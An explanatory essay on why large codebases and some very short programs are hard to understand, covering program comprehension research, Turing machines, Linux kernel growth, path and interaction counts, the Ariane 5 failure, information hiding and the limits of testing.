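# Why Large Software Is Hard to Understand, and Why Some Very Short Programs Are Harder

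## What does it mean to understand a program?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly. People write most programs as source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python or C, and divide it into functions. A function is a named piece of code, usually a few to a few dozen lines long, that takes inputs and returns a result. A software system's codebase is all of its source code. A small phone app may have thousands of lines, while a web browser or an operating system may have tens of millions.

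A patient reader who knows what every instruction does may still not understand a program. Most pieces of a large codebase are easy, but there are far more of them than one person can take in. Some programs of only a few lines are also hard, because nobody has found a way to predict the result, even though anyone can follow each step. Software engineers mostly study large codebases, while mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists mostly study the short programs, and the two groups do not always mean the same thing by "understand".

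### Five things called understanding

Here is a complete function in Python that returns the largest number in a list.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The first line names the function and its input. The next line takes the first number in the list (Python counts positions from zero) as the best so far. The loop then goes through the remaining numbers, and any number greater than the best so far replaces it. The last line returns the best number found.

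A reader can predict the output for one input by working through the code step by step. With the list 3, 8, 5, the best value starts at 3, becomes 8, and stays 8 because 5 is not greater, so the function returns 8. This takes care but no insight, since somebody could do it correctly without noticing that the function finds a maximum.

Tracing every path through the code is more demanding. Each number after the first either beats the best so far or doesn't, so a list of three numbers allows four paths and a list of 21 allows $2^{20}$, about a million. An empty list takes a separate path, because it has no first number and Python stops with an error. A competent reader sees that every pass through the loop has the same two branches and reasons about those instead of tracing a million paths one by one.

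Understanding a program can also mean stating a property that holds for all inputs. Here, for any list with at least one number, the result is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many lists, but a short argument can. Before the loop starts, `best` is the largest number examined so far, because only one has been examined. Each pass through the loop keeps this true, whichever branch the program takes, so it is still true at the end, when the loop has covered the whole list. Working through the argument also reveals its assumptions. Python has a special value, "not a number", that makes every greater-than comparison involving it false. If it comes first in the list, the function returns it no matter what follows.

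Working out why code is written as it is can be easy or impossible. A reader can see that starting `best` at 0 would give the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers. But the reader can't tell why the function fails on an empty list instead of returning something harmless. The author may have wanted an obvious failure or may never have thought about empty lists, and the six lines would be the same in either case.

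Finally, somebody may need to change the function safely. Suppose a colleague wants it to return 0 for an empty list, which takes two more lines. If weather station code elsewhere in the codebase uses the error to detect that a sensor has sent no readings, that code will now report a temperature of zero degrees. Whether the change is safe depends on every place that calls the function, and studying the function alone won't reveal those places.

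Research on program comprehension has never fully resolved this ambiguity. Clayton, Rugaber and Wills, in *On the Knowledge Required to Understand a Program*, complained that their field had "no agreed-upon definition or test of understanding". In practice, experimenters settle the matter by choosing a task. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) accepts that, in a sense, "the task defines what 'comprehension' means". Wyrich (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, catalogued 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019. Of these, 26 asked people for a program's output and 22 for a summary, but only one asked for a trace of the execution and only one for a judgement on whether the code was correct. Three had people extend the code, and two had them refactor it (reorganise it without changing what it does).

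In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) proposed defining comprehension as a person's "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", and divided that meaning into what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended. Wyrich also reports that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension mostly found no correlation between them. This would be expected if the measures capture different abilities, but noisy measurement could also produce it.

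### Black-box and white-box understanding

Programmers also use a rougher distinction that is useful in practice. Black-box understanding is knowing what a component does for its users without knowing how, while white-box understanding is knowing, step by step, how it produces its results. In *Understanding Large-Scale Software*, Levy and Feitelson found that the experienced developers they interviewed made this distinction at every scale, from a single function to a whole system.

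Python has a built-in function, `max`, that finds the largest item. Millions of people use it, and very few have looked at its code. They know that it takes a non-empty list and returns the largest element, which is enough for nearly every purpose. From the documentation, they can predict its outputs and state a property that holds for all inputs, but they can't trace its paths or repair it.

Black-box understanding relies on documentation rather than code, but *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* points out that whoever produces that knowledge needs a deeper comprehension. Neither black-box nor white-box understanding covers the reasons behind a design, so two people could know every step of `largest` and still disagree about why it fails on an empty list.

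Understanding a whole codebase can involve more than understanding its code. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how experts' eye movements might guide newcomers through unfamiliar code, distinguishes "program comprehension", which can include a project's architecture, documentation and diagrams, from "code comprehension", which ideally concerns only the code.

### The Turing machine

Theorists study a model much smaller than Python, because any proof about Python would have to deal with all of its hundreds of features. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) compared a person working out a number to a machine with a finite number of "conditions", now called states, and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine, now called a Turing machine, has an unlimited tape with one symbol on each square, a head positioned over one square at a time,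 and a finite table of rules. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule specifies what symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next.

The following machine has two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1. It starts in state A on a blank tape, which has 0 on every square.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
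|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

A program halts if it stops instead of running forever. This machine halts after six steps. Its head visits only four squares, shown in the last column.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
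| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | right | B | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | left | A | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | left | B | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | left | A | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | right | B | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | right | halt | 1 1 1 1 |

Six steps is also the most that any two-state, two-symbol machine can run from a blank tape before halting, according to the table of known values in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025).

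Other two-state machines never halt. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* writes 0 in one state and 1 in the other, moving right and switching state at each step, so it prints 0101 and so on forever. We can prove this without running the machine, because the head always arrives at a blank square, and both states have a rule for blank squares that leads to the other state. This is the same sort of reasoning as the argument about `largest`.

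Programmers often use "state" for everything a running program has in memory. For a Turing machine, it means only the numbered conditions in the rule table, so the number of states measures how long the program is. A machine's configuration is its state, head position and tape contents together at a given moment. A machine with two states can pass through infinitely many configurations, as the one printing 0101 does.

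Such a crude device is worth studying because of the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept. It holds that for any problem a computer could solve, there is a Turing machine that solves it, ignoring limits of time and memory. `largest`, for example, has an equivalent rule table, though it is long and tedious. So if no Turing machine can do a certain job, no Python program can either.

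### Neural networks and their weights

Some programs contain a part that nobody wrote. In an artificial neural network, that part is a set of stored numbers called weights. The network computes its output by multiplying its inputs by the weights, adding up the products, applying a simple fixed operation, and repeating this through several layers. One common fixed operation replaces any negative result with zero.

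A network small enough to check by hand can find the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its first layer has three units, which compute *a* − *b*, *b* and −*b* and replace negative results by zero. The output adds the first two results and subtracts the last:

$$\max(a,b)=r(a-b)+r(b)-r(-b),\qquad r(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For inputs 3 and 8, the units give 0, 8 and 0, and the output is 8. Nine weights determine this network's behaviour: 1 and −1 for the first unit, 0 and 1 for the second, 0 and −1 for the third, and 1, 1 and −1 for the output. Flipping the signs of the first unit's two weights and of the output weight attached to it makes the network return the smaller number instead, with no change to the code that does the multiplying and adding.

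A person chose the weights in this toy example, but a real network gets its weights from training. They start out as random numbers. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People write the training program and choose the examples, but they don't choose the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Written code usually carries traces of its author's thinking, such as the name `best` in the function above, while a weight is just a number like −0.0137. Anyone with the weights and a computer can inspect every multiplication and find the output for a given input, but the weights aren't divided into the named parts with stated jobs that make ordinary code readable.

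### Three obstacles

When people call a program impossible to understand, they may be running into any of three obstacles.

A program can be hard to understand because there is too much of it, even if no single line is difficult. Reading a ten-million-line codebase once, at five seconds per line, would take one person about seven years of full-time work, and by then colleagues would have rewritten much of it. Adding people, improving tools and treating well-chosen parts as black boxes all help.

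A program can also be hard to understand because the reader doesn't know the purpose of its parts, even when the code is very short. Clayton and colleagues studied a widely used 102-line Fortran program that finds where a mathematical function equals zero, and listed each fact they needed to make sense of it. Of the 71 items they recorded, 57 drew on knowledge of the mathematics of root finding, and five marked places whose purpose they could not determine in one reading. One loop repeatedly halves a number until adding it to 1 no longer makes a difference. A reader who doesn't know how computers round will think the loop pointless, and even one who does can't tell from those lines what the tiny number is for. This was a pilot study of one program, so the counts don't generalise. But the missing knowledge had to come from elsewhere in the program, a textbook or the author, because rereading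 the same lines would not have supplied it.

The remaining obstacle is behaviour with no known shortcut or proof. A shortcut is a way to get a program's result in substantially fewer steps than running it. The Python function below expresses a problem that Blanchard and colleagues describe. The problem is equivalent to whether a certain six-state Turing machine halts.

```python
def meet():
    a, b = 1, 2
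    while a != b:
        if a > b:
            a, b = a - b, 4*b + 2
        else:
            a, b = 2*a + 1, b - a
    return a
```

The pair starts at 1 and 2, then becomes 3 and 1, then 2 and 6, then 5 and 4, then 1 and 18. The function returns if the two numbers are ever equal. The code is very short and its purpose is clear. It takes no input, so there is only one run to predict. Yet whether that run ever ends was still an open question when Blanchard and colleagues wrote in 2025. Probability estimates suggest that it never ends, but they don't prove it. Having more programmers read the code or interviewing its author would not settle the question.

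A program's behavior can be hard to work out to different degrees. Nobody may have found an analysis yet, there may be no method faster than running the program, or the answer may be unprovable in a given system of mathematics. These difficulties differ from the halting problem, where the proof rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't rule out finding the answer for any particular program.

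So "incomprehensible" has no single technical meaning, and a claim that uses it is only as clear as its account of what cannot be done, by whom, and with what means. "No one understands this codebase" usually means that no single person could trace all its paths in a working lifetime, though a team may still predict its behaviour well enough to sell it. "No proof exists in this system of axioms" applies to every person and every computer, even with unlimited time, but only as long as they keep to those axioms. "No known method works" applies only to the methods known at the time. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had earlier proved the maximum running time for four-state Turing machines, predicted that nobody would ever prove the maximum for five states, but it was proved in 2024, as Blanchard and colleagues recount.

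## Why can one person understand a function but not a large codebase?

An expert who reads an ordinary function can usually follow every path through it, say what each variable means and predict the output for a given input. Levy and Feitelson observe that nobody can do this for a large system, because there is too much code. Volume is the most obvious obstacle, but others grow faster. If a codebase doubles in size, the reading doubles, while the number of pairs of functions that might affect each other roughly quadruples. The number of possible paths can double with a single added if-statement. (A few very short functions, such as `meet`, defeat every reader too, but not because of their size.)

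### The time it takes to read

The Linux kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. On 1 November 2026 its source files contained 41,605,120 lines, according to a count by the news site Phoronix, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About 31.4 million of those lines were code, and the rest were comments or blank. The total depends on the counting tool. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four tools on a version from June 2026 and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million. The lowest came from the tool that Phoronix uses, which by default skips about two million lines of hardware descriptions.

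Suppose somebody reads 200 lines an hour, or one every 18 seconds, which allows for some thought about each line. At that rate, 41.6 million lines take about 208,000 hours, which is 104 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Leaving out comments and blank lines reduces this to 79 years. Even at five seconds a line, reading everything takes 29 years.

Nobody needs to read all of the Linux kernel with equal care. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the kernel consists of drivers, the code that operates particular devices, and any one computer uses only a few of them. The largest driver, for AMD's graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines and includes long files of hardware definitions that are mostly generated data. But even a reader who could safely skip nine-tenths of the kernel would need ten years to read the rest.

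Skipping can work very well on a smaller system. Levy and Feitelson describe a case study in which Aniket Kulkarni set out to understand 500,000 lines of code to reuse them, and eventually found about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding the whole. At 200 lines an hour, that is three weeks of reading instead of 15 months. But Kulkarni had to find those lines first, and knowing what to skip takes some understanding of the system.

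### The code changes in the meantime

The kernel also grows while people read it. Leemhuis puts the average growth at 400,000 lines per version, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports a new version about every two months. Our reader gets through about 67,000 lines in that time, so the kernel grows about six times as fast as one person can read it.

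A codebase's growth in size doesn't count edits to existing lines, which can make what someone has already learned out of date. Linux developers submit most new work during a merge window, a period of about two weeks at the start of each version's development. The news site LWN reported that in early 2025 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called one merge window "tiny" but said that for Linux this still meant half a million changed lines and more than 10,000 commits, or recorded sets of changes.

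The pace has since almost doubled. Slashdot reports 10,034 commits for that merge window and 19,671 for the one that ended in November 2026. Spending five minutes on each commit in the later window would take about 1,640 hours, most of a working year. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that 3,021 developers contributed to the previous version, 807 of them for the first time. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, said that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 networking changes in one batch looked like low-priority fixes and cleanups produced with AI. The maintainers also use AI models to help review changes, but Kicinski said these "can only do so much". *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds thinks the increase may have causes besides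 AI, and mentions that people expect maintainers to support version 7.4 for longer than usual.

### Paths, settings and pairs

Even if we had unlimited time and the code stopped changing, we would still have to work out what it does in every situation, and the number of situations grows much faster than the number of lines. Here is a function that calculates what a customer pays in a shop.

```python
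def total(price, member, coupon):
    if member:
        price = price * 0.9
    if coupon:
        price = price - 20
    if price < 75:
        price = price + 5
    return price
```

Members get 10% off, a coupon then takes off 20, and any order that comes to less than 75 after discounts has a delivery charge of 5. On an order of 100, a member without a coupon pays 90 and a non-member with a coupon pays 80, both with free delivery. A member with a coupon owes 70 after the discounts, so the delivery charge applies and the total is 75. Somebody who tested each discount separately on this order would never see the delivery charge.

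Each if-statement has two ways through, so $n$ of them in sequence have up to $2^n$ paths. If the statements are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't settle the outcome of another, all of those paths are possible. Twenty such statements give $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576 paths. Checking one path per second would take 12 days without a break, and with 40 statements it would take nearly 35,000 years. A rough count by one of sk's tools puts the number of branching points in the kernel at about 2.7 million, or one for every 12 lines of code, so an average stretch of 240 lines has 20.

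The function `largest` can also have a million paths, but the same reasoning covers them all. Twenty different if-statements can be nearly as easy to understand if each affects something separate, because a reader can consider them one at a time. They become hard when a later test depends on a value that earlier branches may have changed, as the delivery charge does.

The number of conditions in which a program can start multiplies in the same way as the number of paths, or routes, it can take during a run. A program with 30 on-off settings has $2^{30}$ combinations, or 1,073,741,824, and trying each for one second would take 34 years. Most programs also keep numbers, text and files, so they have far more than 30 things that can vary. When a function relies on stored values like these, it can return different results for the same inputs, and predicting the result requires knowing what else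 in the codebase might have changed those values.

Functions can also affect one another. Among $n$ functions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 functions have 45 pairs and 10,000 have 49,995,000. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take one person 417 working years. In almost all pairs, the two functions have nothing to do with each other, and programmers divide code into modules partly to keep it that way. But two functions can interact without either calling the other. One might fill up a disk that the other needs, or change a setting that the other reads. Checking for calls between two functions is therefore not enough to show that the pair is harmless. Some problems also occur only when three functions interact, and 10,000 functions form about 167 billion groups of three.

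All these figures are upper limits, and real programs reach only a small fraction of the cases counted. Nobody could check the cases one at a time, so anyone who understands a program of any size must rely on arguments that cover many cases at once.

### How much a reader can hold in mind

Such arguments require the reader to think about several pieces of code together. Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, is small. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated its span at about seven items. Nelson Cowan, reviewing later experiments in 2001, put it closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

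However, an item can be a large familiar unit. Somebody who knows `largest` can hold it in mind as "the maximum" rather than as six lines, which leaves room for other items. This works as long as the omitted details don't matter. Over the years, people can also learn far more than four things about a codebase, and they can write notes. The limit applies to how many unfamiliar pieces a person can relate to one another at once. Four pieces form six pairs, and ten form 45.

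One experiment gives some idea of how programmers cope. Koenemann and Robertson, in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), gave 12 experienced programmers a 636-line program for formatting text and asked each to make one change, such as adding boldface or centring the page headers. The program had a short main part and 39 functions and procedures. Participants could ask to see any code or documentation, one piece at a time, and talked aloud as they worked.

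At 200 lines an hour, reading the whole program would have taken a little over three hours. The participants finished in 15 to 44 minutes. On average they looked at a fifth of the functions and procedures, which contained less than a third of the lines, and nobody looked at more than about half the code. About a quarter of the functions never came up, even as a name in something else they read. Participants guessed what code did from its name, looked for the part they needed to change, and ignored whatever seemed irrelevant. Across all the sessions, Koenemann and Robertson found only two cases of someone intensively working through the execution of code to understand it.

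The participants generally did well, but they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Most of these mistakes would have shown up immediately if the participants had been able to run their changes. In an earlier experiment, Littman and colleagues found that systematic reading was as common as reading only what the task required. Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference between that result and their own to their program's greater size, and argue that systematic reading takes too much effort as programs grow.

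Participants also complained about the effort of switching between two pieces of information, as one would expect if working memory were the bottleneck. But Koenemann and Robertson didn't measure working memory, and they handed out information one piece at a time, which may have added to the effort. Participants did report that they had worked in their normal way.

### What experienced developers mean by understanding a system

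Levy and Feitelson point out that most controlled experiments on comprehension use short pieces of code, so the results reveal little about how anyone comes to understand a whole system. For their own study, they interviewed 11 developers, architects, managers and company founders for about an hour each. The participants had between 4 and 28 years of experience.

The interviewer divided software into four layers and asked what it meant to understand each. Functions are at the bottom. A class is a group of functions that share stored data, such as a bank account's balance and the functions that deposit and withdraw money. A package is a collection of classes that does one job, such as compressing files, and that other software can reuse. The system is the whole product.

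For most participants, understanding a function meant knowing its contract, which is what goes in, what comes out and what the function is for. This black-box understanding is not enough when the function does something the contract leaves out, and the person using it then has to read the code. For example, the function may change a value elsewhere in the program, go wrong when two parts of the program call it at once, or run too slowly for a new use.

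A class makes this harder, because its functions share data. Whether a withdrawal succeeds depends on the balance, which other functions may have changed. One participant said that beyond a certain level of complexity "abstractions always leak", meaning that details a design is supposed to hide eventually affect people who relied on not having to know them. Packages are easier in this respect, particularly those written by an outside company, which has to make them work in systems it has never seen. Levy and Feitelson conclude that, by their definition, the package is the only layer that people can really understand as a black box.

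At the top layer, participants talked much less about code. They said that understanding a system meant knowing its modules, how data flows between them and why the designers divided it up that way. Some of the reasons are historical. One participant cited Thunderbird, a desktop email program. Someone who reads email in a browser may wonder why Thunderbird exists, and won't understand the system without knowing what need its developers were trying to meet.

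Participants also described two kinds of understanding besides black-box and white-box. One is knowledge of the original author's assumptions, which Levy and Feitelson call "unboxable" because studying the code won't recover it. It comes from documents or from talking to the author, and a team can lose it when somebody leaves. A developer with 17 years' experience said, "There are parts in the code that nobody knows very well today". The team could still fix bugs in those parts, but nobody knew the thinking behind them. The other kind, "out-of-the-box" comprehension, is knowledge of what happens beneath the code, such as how the computer arranges data in memory. Developers rarely need it except to make a program run faster.

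When the researchers asked how people understand software, many participants described ways to avoid having to. Several said that systems change too quickly to be worth studying deeply, so they learn what they need when they need it. They judge an outside package by its popularity or by who wrote it, and then learn only how to use it. Some change the code as they think best and rely on automated tests to show whether anything else has broken. One called such tests an "automation of understanding", although two others advised against depending on them. Participants had mixed views of comments in the code, because people often change code without updating the comments, and one manager's policy was to "respect them and suspect them".

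Levy and Feitelson conclude that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code and takes different skills. When participants ranked aids to comprehension, they put source code and its comments first for understanding a single function, but a design document first for maintaining a package. One participant had founded a software company on an idea about system structure and served as its chief technology officer without having a strong programming background or writing any of the code. Participants also rated statements about a system's architecture, or overall structure, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). "Everyone in the development groups is familiar with the architecture" averaged −0.78, so often only part of the team knew even the outline of a system.

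The study is small and exploratory. Ten of the 11 participants were men, and all came from a few companies in one country. The interviewer was a software architect with 18 years' experience, and he and his co-author already had a model of system comprehension before they began. They tried to reduce bias by asking open questions and analysing the transcripts separately before comparing notes, and they call for larger studies. More fundamentally, interviews record how people think they understand software, and nobody tested whether these 11 people understood their systems well.

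Understanding functions and understanding systems may not be entirely separate activities. Levy and Feitelson call system understanding "largely detached from code", but most participants said it includes some important low-level details, which leaking abstractions would explain. The interviews give good reason to think that someone can be excellent at reading functions and poor at understanding systems, but less reason to think that anyone can understand a system well while knowing nothing about its code.

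### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number that was too big for the space the software allotted to it.

The rocket had two identical navigation units, one active and one on standby, which measured its position and movement and sent the results to the main computer. Their software came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch. Its results were meaningful only while the rocket stood still, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. During that time it calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

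Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit, running the same software on nearly the same measurements, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. As it did so, it sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart, and its self-destruct system went off as designed.

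Several decisions had to combine to produce this result, and most had a reasonable justification.

| Decision | Reason for it | Consequence on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the alignment software running after lift-off | On Ariane 4 it let engineers restart an interrupted countdown without a realignment of 45 minutes or more, and they used it once, in 1989 | It served no purpose, but was still running when the value grew too large |
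| Carry the software over with few changes | It had worked well on Ariane 4 | It kept assumptions about Ariane 4's flight path |
| Protect only four of the seven values at risk of a conversion error | The computer had a workload limit of 80%, and engineers believed that the other three values could not get too large | One of those three did |
| Shut down a unit after any software error | Engineers expected random hardware faults, which would leave the other unit working | Both units had the same design error |
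| Use simulated navigation units in tests of the whole system | Engineers regarded the real units as already proven, and including them would have made the simulation less precise | The tests never ran the real software on Ariane 5's flight path |

Someone could have understood the conversion code without knowing whether it would work on Ariane 5. The code works whenever the value fits into 16 bits, which it always did on Ariane 4. Whether it would fit on Ariane 5 depended on the flight path, which appears nowhere in the code. The Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three values unprotected, and says that the volume of project documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. Levy and Feitelson call this kind of knowledge unboxable.

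The Inquiry Board questions running the alignment software after lift-off on any rocket, objects to shutting down essential equipment because of a software error, and criticizes the project partners' joint agreement to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the navigation unit's specification. A ground test that fed the unit simulated measurements from the planned flight would have exposed the problem. When investigators ran such a simulation afterwards, the units failed in the same way. The project's tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections before the flight, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency (ESA) summary of the inquiry. The remedies ESA announced included better communication, so that the people responsible for the whole rocket would learn how each piece of equipment behaves when it fails, and the people responsible for the equipment would learn how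 the rocket would use it.

### Why understanding does not simply add up

The idea that anyone who understood each function in a codebase would understand the whole is partly right. A codebase is only functions and the data they work on, and the computer adds nothing else when it runs them together. People can also combine what they know about separate functions when the contracts include everything they need. For example, if `largest` returns the highest number in a list and a similar function returns the lowest, subtracting the lowest from the highest gives the spread, and nobody has to reread either loop to be sure of it.

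But much of what a reader learns from a single function is conditional. The conversion on Ariane 5 was correct if the number was small enough, and `largest` returns the maximum if the list isn't empty and contains only ordinary numbers. Whether those conditions hold depends on the rest of the codebase, and sometimes on the world outside it. A person could learn such a fact about each of 10,000 functions and still not know whether the program works. Somebody also has to check the conditions wherever one function relies on another, and that work grows with the number of connections.

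Dividing the reading among many people makes the volume manageable, but it also makes it harder to check how the functions interact. Suppose 100 people each study 100 of the 10,000 functions. Each person covers 4,950 pairs, or 495,000 altogether. In the other 49.5 million pairs, 99% of all pairs, different people read the two functions. Giving related functions to the same person would leave far fewer than 99% of the real interactions split between readers. Those that were still split would be easy to miss, because each reader may understand their own part completely. On Ariane 5, the navigation unit's supplier followed the specification it had received, which didn't include how fast the new rocket would fly.

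## How do people work on software that nobody fully understands?

Engineers arrange code so that people can safely ignore nearly all of the millions of pairs of functions that no single reader covers. They also test code whose workings they don't know, and read only the parts that a task seems to need. These habits save a lot of reading, but each sometimes fails.

### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

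In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two designs for a small program that makes an index. Given a line such as "large software system", the program adds the rotations "software system large" and "system large software", then sorts all the resulting lines alphabetically. The obvious design has one module for each stage, such as reading, rotating or sorting the lines. But all these modules work directly on the stored text, so changing how the program stores text means changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text and the others get characters by calling its functions. A programmer can then change how the text is stored by rewriting only that module.

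In the method Parnas called information hiding, designers list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hide each one in its own module. Other programmers need to know only the module's interface, which lists the functions they may call and what each takes and returns. Suppose designers divide 10,000 functions equally among 100 modules that affect one another only through their interfaces. A reader then has to consider the pairs of functions inside each module and the pairs of modules, which total just under 500,000, instead of nearly 50 million pairs of functions.

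A maintainer can safely change how a function works if other programs rely only on its documented behavior. But Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation says. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. Suppose a Python function called `largest` goes through a list and keeps each number that is greater than the largest so far. A maintainer changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and the function still returns the largest number. But Python treats 1 and 1.0 as equal, so if they are the largest values in a list, the function now returns whichever comes last instead of whichever comes first. A program that used to print 1 may now print 1.0, and another program that reads the output and expects a whole number may fail.

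Python's developers faced a choice of this kind with dictionaries, tables that match keys to values. In version 3.6, dictionaries began to keep items in the order a program added them, and the developers warned programmers in the release notes not to rely on this. In version 3.7, they made the order an official part of the language. Go's developers instead made loops over that programming language's equivalent tables visit the items in a varying order, so that nobody could come to depend on a particular one.

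Information hiding also requires designers to guess correctly what will change. In Parnas's index program, changing how text is stored affects one module, but indexing pictures too would affect nearly all the modules, because their interfaces are designed to handle only characters.

### Parts that interact weakly

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, argued in 1962 that complex systems in nature and society often have a structure that makes them easier to understand. In these systems, which he called nearly decomposable, parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. One of his examples was a building whose rooms are well insulated from each other but divided into cubicles by thin partitions.

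A small version shows why this helps. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat passes between the cubicles in a room at rate $a$, and between each cubicle and the one opposite it in the other room at a much lower rate $b$. If $D$ is the difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms, then

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-2bD,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(t)=D(0)\,e^{-2bt}.$$

Differences inside a room shrink roughly as $e^{-2at}$. If $a$ is 100 times $b$, each room settles to a nearly even temperature long before the two rooms match. The equation for $D$ contains only the averages, so we can ignore the individual cubicles when working out how one room will affect the other. A good interface similarly reduces everything that happens inside a module to a few facts that matter elsewhere.

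The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because only a little heat leaks through a thick wall, whereas software modules that interact weakly usually interact rarely, and a rare interaction can still have its full effect. On Ariane 5, the alignment software served no purpose after liftoff, but an error in handling one number inside it led to the rocket's destruction.

### Testing instead of understanding

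A test runs code on chosen inputs and checks the result. Large projects keep thousands of tests and run them after every change, so a developer who doesn't know what else depends on a function can change it and see which tests fail. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test for checking the work of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code with little supervision. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. A property test generates many inputs and checks that the results follow a general rule. A differential test compares the program with another that should give the same results.

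For `largest`, a property test could generate 1,000 random lists and check that the result is in the list and that no item is greater. This test would pass on a list that began with Python's "not a number" value, even though `largest` then ignores the rest of the list. A test that every item is less than or equal to the result would fail on that list. The two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so an author who hadn't thought of this case would have no reason to prefer one to the other. A differential test could compare the results with those of `max`, which also returns "not a number" for such a list. But Python doesn't treat that value as equal even to itself, so a simple comparison would report a difference even though both functions returned "not a number".

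Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. (A few programs come with a proof that covers every input.) If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests will miss it 90% of the time, and getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 30,000 tests. A service that handles a million requests a day would hit the fault about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use, which was not true of the system tests for Ariane 5.

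Somebody also has to decide what the right result is. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee complained that teams judge an agent's work by existing tests because those tests are available, even though they may be out of date or the agent may have found a better solution.

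### Reading what a task needs

Koenemann and Robertson's participants read less than a third of the program they were changing, and people who review other developers' changes are also selective. *Modern Code Review* describes a 2025 study by Gonçalves and colleagues, which found that reviewers read from the first file to the last mostly when a change has fewer than 175 lines. With larger changes, they choose an order by difficulty, and some skim the easy parts first. Selective readers have to decide what to skip before they understand it, so they miss relevant code that looks irrelevant.

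Even so, comprehension takes up most of a developer's day. Xia and colleagues (2018) recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers on seven projects over 3,148 working hours, and reported that about 58% of the time went into understanding programs. Those recordings predate AI coding tools, and the share may be quite different now. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) still cites that study for the claim that comprehension is the largest part of the work. The interviews by Lyu and colleagues suggest that effort has shifted further from writing code. One interviewee said that code now takes no effort to write, "but we put a lot of effort into reviewing it".

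If developers spend 58% of their time on comprehension, tools that did everything else instantly would make them only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.58), assuming comprehension took as long as before. Another of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees reported doing in a day what used to take two to four weeks. This is an estimate from memory by somebody who builds these tools, but if it is even roughly right, the developer must be understanding code much faster than before or understanding less of it.

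### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce a theory in their heads, and that code and documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory of some activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and they can see how to fit in a new feature.

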